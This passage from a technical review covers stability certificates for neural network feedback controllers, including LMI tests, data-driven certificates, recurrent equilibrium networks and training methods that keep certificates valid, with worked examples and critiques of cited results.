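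Intervals can also include plants that do not exist. Shortening a pendulum strengthens both its gravity term and its response to torque, but the intervals let one rise while the other falls. But a single P works for every matrix in the intervals, so the proof also covers a plant whose coefficients drift within them during operation.

### Staying close to a reference model

Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, ask a different question, which is how far the network-controlled plant can stray from a trusted linear closed loop that starts in the same state. They write the difference between the two controllers as the network's Jacobian times the difference in states, plus a training error, and describe the training error and the plant's nonlinearity by IQCs. An LMI then gives a number γ such that

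‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ√(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²),

where y and ŷ are the outputs of the two loops, d is the reference signal, x̂ is the state of the reference model, and ‖·‖² is the integral of the square over time.

In their first case study, a network with 13 tanh neurons moves a single-link robot arm, θ'' = −10 sin θ − 2θ' + τ, where τ is the torque. For angles up to 90 degrees they report γ = 0.040. From this they draw a band around the reference trajectory and state that the arm's angle always stays inside it. That does not follow, because a bound on an integral allows brief large deviations. A deviation of 1 that lasts 0.0001 seconds has a norm of only 0.01. Such a band needs a bound on the largest deviation at any moment, which their second theorem provides.

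The printed derivatives for the arm are also inconsistent with the bound, so at least one of them must be wrong. The derivatives imply that the network's torque increases with the angle at a rate of 11.21 near zero. The linearised arm then obeys θ'' = 1.21θ − 2θ' plus a reference term. This system is unstable, so no finite γ could hold.

The second case study replaces the guidance controller of an Apollo-type capsule landing on Mars with a network that has three hidden layers of 40 neurons. It treats drag and wind as uncertainty and uses a linear fit to the capsule's motion as the reference model. The bounds are between 0.10 and 0.20 for the three position coordinates and between 0.012 and 0.024 for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings, the capsule started more than 8 km away along one horizontal axis and about 4 km away along the other. The final errors ranged from −170 to 70 m along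 the first axis and from −460 to 90 m along the second. A 20% bound on a position that starts kilometres away would not by itself guarantee an accurate landing.

### Certificates from measured trajectories

If the plant's matrices are unknown, measurements can replace them. In *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026) record n + m steps of a plant with n states and m inputs. They put the states in a matrix X, the inputs in Q and the next states in X⁺. If X stacked on Q is invertible, any state-input pair (h, q) is a linear combination of the recorded pairs with coefficients g, and the next state is X⁺g. Writing the LMI in terms of g eliminates Aₚ and Bₚ.

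Without noise, this is equivalent to solving for Aₚ and Bₚ first, because the data determine them exactly. But if a disturbance e acts on the plant during the recording, many plants could have produced the data, and the LMI, with one more unknown, certifies all of them together.

For the linearised pendulum, three steps of data are enough to certify an ellipse. Its area is 1.760 without a disturbance and 1.417 with one, a loss of 20%. The assumed disturbance is tiny. The sum of its squares in each state over the three steps stays below 5 × 10⁻⁷, so no single value can exceed about 0.0007 rad or 0.0007 rad/s. The model also omits the measurement error that a real sensor would add to the states.

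The theorem fixes the number of steps at n + m, so a longer recording cannot average out the disturbance. Closed-loop recordings are also a problem because a tanh network is almost linear near the equilibrium. Its output there is nearly a fixed combination of the states, which makes X stacked on Q nearly singular. For the one-state plant h⁺ = 1.1h + q with q = −0.5 tanh(h), starting from 0.1, the ratio q/h is −0.4983 at the first step and −0.4994 at the second. Separating the plant's own dynamics from its response to q depends on that 0.2% difference, which a small disturbance can hide. Zhang and colleagues note that an open-loop experiment can produce suitable data, and leave weaker conditions on closed-loop data to future work.

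### A cheaper test for positive systems

For some plants, a much smaller test replaces the LMI. A plant is positive if states that start nonnegative stay nonnegative, as concentrations and tank levels do. In continuous time, h' = Aₚh is positive exactly when Aₚ has no negative off-diagonal entries. *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity* (2024) applies this idea to systems with neural network controllers.

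The core of the argument is short. A two-layer network without biases, with activations in the sector [0, 1], computes q = K(h)h. The matrix K(h) is W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁, where S₁ and S₂ are diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. Every entry of K(h) therefore lies within ± the matching entry of

Γ = |W₃||W₂||W₁|,

where |W| replaces each entry by its absolute value. Let Bₚ have no negative entries, and suppose that Aₚ − BₚΓ has no negative off-diagonal entries and Aₚ + BₚΓ is Hurwitz. Then some vector p with positive entries makes every entry of pᵀ(Aₚ + BₚΓ) negative. The function V = Σ pᵢ|hᵢ| falls exponentially along every trajectory, because the magnitudes |hᵢ| grow no faster than they would under Aₚ + BₚΓ.

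Suppose that Aₚ has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2), that Bₚ = (1, 0)ᵀ, and that the network's weights give Γ = (0.45, 0.32). Then the off-diagonal entries of Aₚ − BₚΓ, 0.68 and 1, are nonnegative, and Aₚ + BₚΓ has negative trace (−3.55) and positive determinant (1.78), so the loop is globally exponentially stable. Both matrices are 2 × 2 regardless of the network's width.

This bound is crude because it adds up the sizes of all paths through the network and ignores cancellation between them. With two layers of 32 neurons and random Gaussian weights, Γ is about 16 times the typical slope of the network when every activation has slope 1. Γ also has no negative entries, so Aₚ + BₚΓ can be Hurwitz only if Aₚ already is. The test can therefore show that a network does not destabilise a stable positive plant, but showing that a network stabilises an unstable one would require a sector bound that accounts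 for the sign of the feedback.

### Implicit networks and linear controllers

An implicit network has no layers, and its activations solve u = σ(Ch + Du + b) for a matrix D that need not be triangular. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) applies the sector LMI to such controllers and requires the largest eigenvalue of |D| to be below 1 for well-posedness. This excludes some well-posed controllers. For example, one neuron with D = −5 fails the test, although v + 5σ(v) = c has exactly one solution for every c if σ never decreases. For slopes of σ in [0, 1], the separate test is unnecessary because the strict sector LMI already guarantees well-posedness.

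The LMI certifies the unstable plant h⁺ = 1.2h + q with two hidden neurons and a full D. The certificate is global because the activation is a leaky ReLU with slopes 0.5 and 1, whose sector excludes zero. The LMI also bounds the running cost, the discounted sum of h² + 0.05q², by 1.30h(0)², compared with an exact cost of 1.07h(0)².

Their comparison with linear control uses the plant h⁺ = 1.5h + q with |q| ≤ 1 and a starting state drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. The first move of any linear controller, even one with memory, has the form d + κh(0). Keeping |q| ≤ 1 for every starting state requires |d| + |κ| ≤ 1, so the best first move is −h(0), which leaves h(1) = 0.5h(0). The expected sum of h² over time is then at least 1/3 + 1/12, or 0.417. A network with two ReLUs can compute q = −1.5h, clipped to [−1, 1]. This brings the state to zero in one step when |h(0)| ≤ 2/3 and in two steps otherwise,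 and the expected sum is 1/3 + 1/36, or 0.361.

The 13% gap is proved, but it comes from clipping. The winning controller is a linear gain followed by a limiter, which is how a linear controller behaves on a motor that saturates. The theorem excludes such controllers from the linear class by requiring linear controllers never to command more than the limit. Calafiore and El Ghaoui acknowledge that no network can be proved better than the best nonlinear static controller, since networks are nonlinear static controllers. In a second example, with two states, they estimate a cost of 1.36 for a clipped linear gain and 3.35 for the best unclipped one they find.

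### Measured run times and the practical limit

Zhang and Xu give the most useful timings, all from one desktop computer. The table compares their fastest relaxed test with the corner test. The plant is a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers whose coefficients are known to within 5%, controlled by a network with two tanh layers of equal size.

| Plant | States | Neurons | Relaxed test | Corner test | Certified volume, relaxed | Certified volume, corners |
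|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 64 | 0.54 s | 2.99 s | 1.560 | 1.561 |
| 1 cart | 2 | 16 | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 carts | 4 | 16 | 0.14 s | 2.15 s | 288.2 | 288.9 |
| 3 carts | 6 | 32 | 0.17 s | 673 s | 2,036 | 2,051 |
| 4 carts | 8 | 32 | 0.32 s | over 3 hours | 22,473 | none |

The corner test becomes impractical between six and eight states. At six states, the relaxed test loses less than 1% of the volume. For four carts, the other two relaxed tests take 6.3 and 7.0 seconds, so the running times of equivalent formulations already differ by a factor of 20.

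The largest network in these timings has 64 neurons. The Mars lander's controller has 120, but Zenati and Aouf bound its Jacobian as a whole, and their inequality must hold for every value the Jacobian can take. With only a few states, the sector LMI could probably handle several hundred neurons if computing time were the only limit. The constraint that links successive time steps would become impractical to compute at a much smaller network size, because it enlarges P.

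Depth is likely to cause trouble earlier than width, because the interval bounds widen from layer to layer. Suppose every neuron has 32 incoming weights of size 0.2 and the first-layer inputs stay within ±0.1. The bounds on the next three layers are then ±0.64, ±3.6 and ±6.4, with lower tanh slopes of 0.88, 0.28 and 0.16. By the fourth layer the local sector is hardly tighter than the global one, so the LMI may find no ellipsoid for an unstable plant. Shrinking the assumed region raises the lower slopes, but the certificate then covers fewer starting states.

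## Training a network so that its certificate survives

A certificate applies to one set of weights, and training changes those weights at every step. Suppose P and Λ satisfy the sector LMI for h' = Ah + σ(Wh), and the largest eigenvalue of the LMI matrix is −μ. Changing W by ΔW changes that matrix by a matrix of norm ‖ΛΔW‖, so the same P and Λ still work if ‖ΛΔW‖ < μ, but may fail if the change is larger. For the two-neuron network at w = 0.5, with Λ = I and P = diag(0.3, 1.5), μ is about 0.03.

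Training can also push a network out of the stable range altogether. For example, the certificate holds for h' = −h + tanh(wh) at w = 0.5. Suppose training starts there, the data come from a system that rests at h = 0.96, and the loss is the squared error in h' at that point, (tanh(0.96w) − 0.96)². The loss falls as w increases to 2.03, so gradient descent carries w past 1, where global stability ends.

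A good fit to the data does not replace a certificate. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, show by simulation that some neural controllers with high test accuracy fail to stabilise the system. As a small example, the plant h' = h + q settles at zero under the controller q = −2h. If a network instead learns q = −2h + 0.02 tanh(100h), its error never exceeds 0.02, but near zero the error cancels the feedback, so the state drifts away from zero and settles near ±0.019. To prevent such failures, Nakamura-Zimmerer et al. build the standard optimal linear controller into the network, so that the slope near the equilibrium is right.

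### Penalties and projections

One way to keep a certificate is to add a penalty to the loss when the LMI fails. In the example above, adding (w − 1)² for w > 1 moves the minimum from w = 2.03 to 1.07, and a penalty ten times as strong moves it to 1.009. Both networks still fail the LMI. The penalty has zero slope at w = 1, where the loss still decreases as w increases, so the minimum lies above 1 however strong the penalty is. Starting the stronger penalty at 0.9 gives w ≈ 0.91, which passes. In a larger network, only testing the final weights can confirm that they pass.

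A barrier such as −log(1 − w) is stricter, because it grows without limit as w approaches 1. The matrix version is minus the logarithm of a determinant. Revay and colleagues point out that the barrier method needs line searches and nested iterations as the weight on the barrier changes.

Another remedy is projection, which replaces the weights after each training step with the nearest ones that satisfy the LMI. For one neuron, this means resetting w to, say, 0.99 whenever it goes higher. With many neurons, the LMI contains the product ΛW of two unknowns. Treating Z = ΛW as a single unknown makes the LMI linear, but the distance from Λ⁻¹Z to the trained weights W₀ is not convex. A practical substitute is to minimise ‖Z − ΛW₀‖.

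With 100 neurons, Z adds 10,000 unknowns to the 5,150 in P and Λ. One factorisation in a general-purpose solver then takes about 10¹² operations, and every projection needs several. Revay and colleagues say earlier methods stayed limited to fairly small networks because they had to satisfy LMIs at every iteration.

### Weights that always pass

The third remedy computes the weights from free variables, using a formula whose output always satisfies the LMI. Revay and colleagues call this a direct parameterisation. Training then adjusts the free variables by ordinary gradient descent, with no constraint to enforce.

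For the firing-rate network h' = −h + σ(Wh + b) with slopes in [0, 1], the LMI for contraction at rate c is equivalent to

(P + WᵀΛ)Λ⁻¹(P + ΛW) ⪯ 4(1 − c)P.

Gokhale and colleagues prove that W satisfies this for some P and Λ exactly when

W = 2√(1 − c) Λ^(−1/2) S P^(1/2) − Λ⁻¹P

for some matrix S with no singular value above 1. One direction takes a line. The formula gives P + ΛW = 2√(1 − c) Λ^(1/2) S P^(1/2), so the left side of the inequality becomes 4(1 − c)P^(1/2)SᵀSP^(1/2), which is at most 4(1 − c)P.

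With one neuron, S is a number s between −1 and 1. Writing r = √(P/Λ) and completing the square gives

w = 2√(1 − c) s r − r² = (1 − c)s² − (r − √(1 − c) s)².

So w never exceeds 1 − c, whatever s and r are. Setting s = 1 and r = √(1 − c) + √(1 − c − w) gives any w up to 1 − c. The formula therefore covers every weight that the LMI allows and no others. The rate c must be positive, because c = 0 also admits w = 1, where the network does not contract.

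Training uses three unconstrained numbers x, y and d, with s = x/√(1 + x²) and r = (y² + ε)e^d for a small ε > 0. For c = 0.1, the choice x = y = 1 and d = 0 gives w ≈ 0.34. When we train these variables on the example that brought w to 2.03, w approaches 0.9 and stays below it. The fit remains poor, since at h = 0.96 the network has h' ≈ −0.26 instead of 0. Training also slows near the limit, because w = 0.9 requires s = 1 and therefore an infinite x. At x = 10, the derivative of s with respect to x is only 0.001.

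With n neurons, the free variables are two n × n matrices X and Y and a vector d:

S = X(I + XᵀX)^(−1/2), P^(1/2) = YᵀY + εI, Λ^(−1/2) = diag(e^d).

For two neurons, take Λ = I and P = r²I with r = 2√(1 − c) cos θ, and let S be a rotation by an angle θ. The formula then gives a matrix W with rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), where a = 2(1 − c) sin 2θ. The largest value of a is 2(1 − c), reached at θ = 45 degrees, and it approaches the limit of 2 from the section on stronger tests as c tends to zero.

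### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Direct parameterisation of such loops began with the recurrent equilibrium network (REN) of Revay and colleagues. A REN is a discrete-time loop with feedthrough,

h_{k+1} = Ah_k + Bu_k, v_k = Ch_k + Du_k, u_k = σ(v_k),

plus inputs, outputs and biases. The feedthrough D lets a REN contain a deep feedforward network. RENs also include all stable linear systems.

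The construction adds an invertible matrix E and writes A = E⁻¹F, B = E⁻¹B̄, C = Λ⁻¹C̄ and D = Λ⁻¹D̄. The REN contracts if some positive definite R makes

H = [[E + Eᵀ − R, −C̄ᵀ, Fᵀ], [−C̄, 2Λ − D̄ − D̄ᵀ, B̄ᵀ], [F, B̄, R]]

positive definite. This condition implies the sector LMI with P = EᵀR⁻¹E, because EᵀR⁻¹E ⪰ E + Eᵀ − R. Every block of H is a simple expression in the unknowns. So Revay and colleagues set H = XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for every X, and read the weights off its blocks.

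For example, take one state and one neuron without feedthrough, and let X have the rows (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Ignoring ε,

H = [[2, −1, 1], [−1, 2, 2], [1, 2, 5]].

The last row gives F = 1, B̄ = 2 and R = 5. The top left entry gives 2E − 5 = 2, so E = 3.5. The middle row gives C̄ = 1 and Λ = 1. The network is

h_{k+1} = (2/7)h_k + (4/7)σ(h_k).

Each step multiplies the difference between two trajectories by a factor between 2/7 and 6/7, so the network contracts, as the construction guarantees.

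The same matrix H ensures that the equation for v has a unique solution, so, as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out, training needs no separate well-posedness condition. Revay and colleagues often get similar quality with a strictly lower triangular D, which takes less computation to run because there is no implicit equation to solve.

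This parameterization is redundant. In Revay and colleagues' benchmark on the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft, the RENs have 75 states and 150 neurons, so X is a 300 × 300 matrix. With triangular D, its 90,000 entries determine about 39,000 weights in A, B, C and D. The benchmark compares these RENs with a plain recurrent network of 340 neurons and an LSTM of 170, each with about 118,000 parameters. Networks with equal parameter counts can therefore have different numbers of independent weights.

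RENs can also be used in controllers. If a linear plant is stable, a controller can simulate a copy of it and feed the difference between the measured and simulated outputs to a REN, whose output drives both the plant and the copy. When the copy is exact, that difference contains only disturbances and the effect of the initial state. The REN's output then does not affect its input, so any contracting REN keeps the loop stable. Revay and colleagues use this idea, called the Youla parameterisation, to train controllers for linear plants under constraints. If the copy is inexact, the REN's output feeds back into its input, and the stability guarantee requires a bound on the model error.

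### Results on images

The image classifier of Gokhale and colleagues gets its weights from this formula, and feedforward networks compute X, Y, d and the bias from each image. The table compares the classifier with two earlier designs that also guarantee a unique equilibrium.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bounded equilibrium network | 98.2% | 71.6% | |
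| Monotone operator equilibrium network | 99.1%, 84,000 parameters | 74.0%, 172,000 parameters | 82.0%, 854,000 parameters |
| Gokhale and colleagues | 99.33%, 89,000 parameters | 78.27%, 134,000 parameters | 82.30%, 134,000 parameters |

On MNIST, the network correctly classifies 23 more images out of 10,000 than the monotone network. The clearest gain is on CIFAR-10 with augmented data, where it matches the monotone network with less than a sixth of the parameters. But the monotone network's weights also do not depend on the image, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the larger set of allowed weights from that of image-dependent weights.

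The certificate ensures that the loop converges to a single equilibrium for each image, but Gokhale and colleagues guarantee only an image-dependent bound on how far that equilibrium moves when the image changes.

They also use the formula to fit a network of eight tanh neurons to a two-tank benchmark and design a controller that brings the level to a chosen value. Contraction of the fitted network does not prove that the real tanks settle. A contracting model also cannot represent a plant that is unstable without control. For that case, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* designs a controller and a state estimator separately, and proves that the combined loop is globally exponentially stable even if it does not contract as a whole.

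### Training a controller for an unknown plant

A feedforward controller for an unstable plant needs local sectors, which change with the weights. No formula of the kind above is available, so training alternates between updating the network and updating the certificate. *Data-Driven Stable Neural Feedback Loop Design* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this without a plant model, using recorded inputs and states in place of Aₚ and Bₚ. Gradient descent first updates the weights so that the network imitates an expert and the weights agree with the current certificate. A semidefinite program then updates the certificate to agree with the weights, subject to the LMI. A multiplier increases the penalty on any remaining mismatch, and the cycle repeats.

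Xiong and colleagues train a controller to steer a car with the same four states as before, using two layers of ten tanh neurons. With equal weight on imitation and on the size of the certified region, the average imitation loss over ten runs is 0.128. Ten times more weight on imitation reduces it to 0.071, but the region shrinks. A model-based version of the method has a loss of 0.150 and a slightly smaller region in seven of ten runs. Xiong and colleagues suggest from this that working directly from data can outperform working from a model. The evidence is weak, because without noise both methods have the same information about the plant, and if each were equally likely to give the larger region in any run, the data-based method would do so in at least seven of ten runs 17% of the time.

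They also repair a trained controller that fails to stabilise the car. The repair changes the weights as little as possible, needs no expert data and takes 0.692 seconds, compared with more than 30 minutes for training a new controller.

The algorithm stops when the squared mismatch between the weights and the certificate falls below 0.005, or after 20 cycles. The proof then applies to a slightly different network, so the final weights need their own LMI test. Xiong and colleagues leave noisy data to future work. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (2025) raises a related problem for linear controllers. Data recorded without feedback contain no information about perturbations of the feedback, so a gain computed from them may tolerate very little change. Rounding a network's weights to run on a small processor is one such change.

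### From the differential equation to code

A strict continuous-time certificate survives small enough Euler steps, as the section on the KYP lemma showed. A simple bound gives a safe step length. Suppose that for any two states a and b the vector field f satisfies

(f(a) − f(b))ᵀ(a − b) ≤ −μ|a − b|² and |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b|,

so μ is the decay margin and L a Lipschitz constant. An Euler step of length δ turns the difference Δ into Δ + δ(f(a) − f(b)), and expanding the square gives

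|Δ_new|² ≤ (1 − 2δμ + δ²L²)|Δ|².

The difference shrinks whenever δ < 2μ/L². The same bound holds for a certificate with a general P if μ and L are defined using the norm √(hᵀPh).

For example, let A = −I and W = 0.5I, with slopes in [0, 1]. Here μ = 0.5, and the simple estimate L ≤ ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ = 1.5 allows step sizes up to 0.44. But the slopes of −h + σ(0.5h) lie between −1 and −0.5, so L = 1 and the bound allows step sizes up to 1. The exact limit is 2, because a step of size δ multiplies the difference between two states, in each coordinate, by 1 − δs, with s between 0.5 and 1. The bound is therefore safe but can be several times too strict. The discrete-time LMI from the section on the KYP lemma gives a sharper test of a chosen step size.

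The backward Euler method evaluates f at the new state instead of the old one. Taking the inner product of the step equation with the new difference shows that

(1 + δμ)|Δ_new| ≤ |Δ|,

so contraction survives for every step length. In exchange, the code must solve an equation at each step.

Between two updates of a digital controller, a physical plant follows its differential equation with a constant input. For a linear plant, the matrices to use in the discrete-time LMI are therefore e^(AₚΔt) and the integral of e^(Aₚt)Bₚ from 0 to Δt, where Δt is the time between updates, rather than their Euler approximations.

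Rounding can break the LMI even with a direct parameterisation, because the formula guarantees it only in exact arithmetic. The constant ε provides some margin, but weights exported in low precision should go through the exact check of P described earlier.

### Memory

A contracting network has exactly one equilibrium for each constant input, so it cannot store a bit, which takes two stable states under the same input. The network h' = −h + tanh(wh + x) has two such states only for w > 1. With w = 2 and x = 0, they are ±0.96. If the state starts at −0.96, a sustained input above 0.53 removes the lower equilibrium and the state rises. Once it is positive, the input can return to zero and the state settles at +0.96. With w < 1, the state returns to zero after any input pulse. A contracting network also cannot sustain an oscillation under a constant input.

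A network with a regional certificate can still store a bit. For w = 2 and x = 0, V = (h − 0.96)² falls for every positive h other than 0.96, so it certifies convergence to the upper state from any positive h. By symmetry, (h + 0.96)² certifies convergence to the lower state from any negative h. The formulas above guarantee global contraction, so training with them excludes this network.

Contraction also makes the influence of past inputs fade. In the earlier digit task, keeping a tenth of the first pixel's influence until the end requires a rate c below 0.098. But a small rate makes the network more sensitive. In the one-neuron network with 0 < w < 1, c is 1 − w, and a constant change in x can move the equilibrium by up to 1/c times as much, or about ten times at c = 0.098. Revay and colleagues let the designer choose the rate, including a setting that gives up the stability guarantee and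 allows trajectories to separate slowly.

### Growth before decay

A state that converges exponentially can still grow at first, by a factor of up to the square root of P's condition number λₘₐₓ/λₘᵢₙ. For the two-neuron network at w = 0.9, this limit is at least 8.8 with the explicit P found earlier.

Much of this growth is real. With σ(v) = v and the starting state (0, 1), the solution is

h₁ = 1.6t e^(−0.1t), h₂ = e^(−0.1t).

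The length of the state vector peaks at about 5.9 near t = 10 and then decays. With tanh, small starting states behave almost the same way. Such a peak could push a drone past its altitude limit or carry the state out of the region where a linear plant model holds.

Fixing P = I during training rules out growth in |h|, but it also excludes some stable networks. For example, the network h₁' = −h₁ + σ(gh₂), h₂' = −h₂ is stable for every g, but P = I certifies it only for |g| < 2.

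Another option is to bound the transient directly. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, unroll a recurrent network over N steps into a feedforward one, then use a semidefinite program to bound how much the last output can change when the inputs and the initial state change. They include the initial state because some controllers restart their network so often that it never reaches a steady state. On a network that predicts tank levels, the bound exceeds the largest response they found by search by about 1% for short sequences and about 30% for long ones. Repeating the calculation for each N up to some horizon bounds the peak output over that period, and the exponential bound covers later steps.
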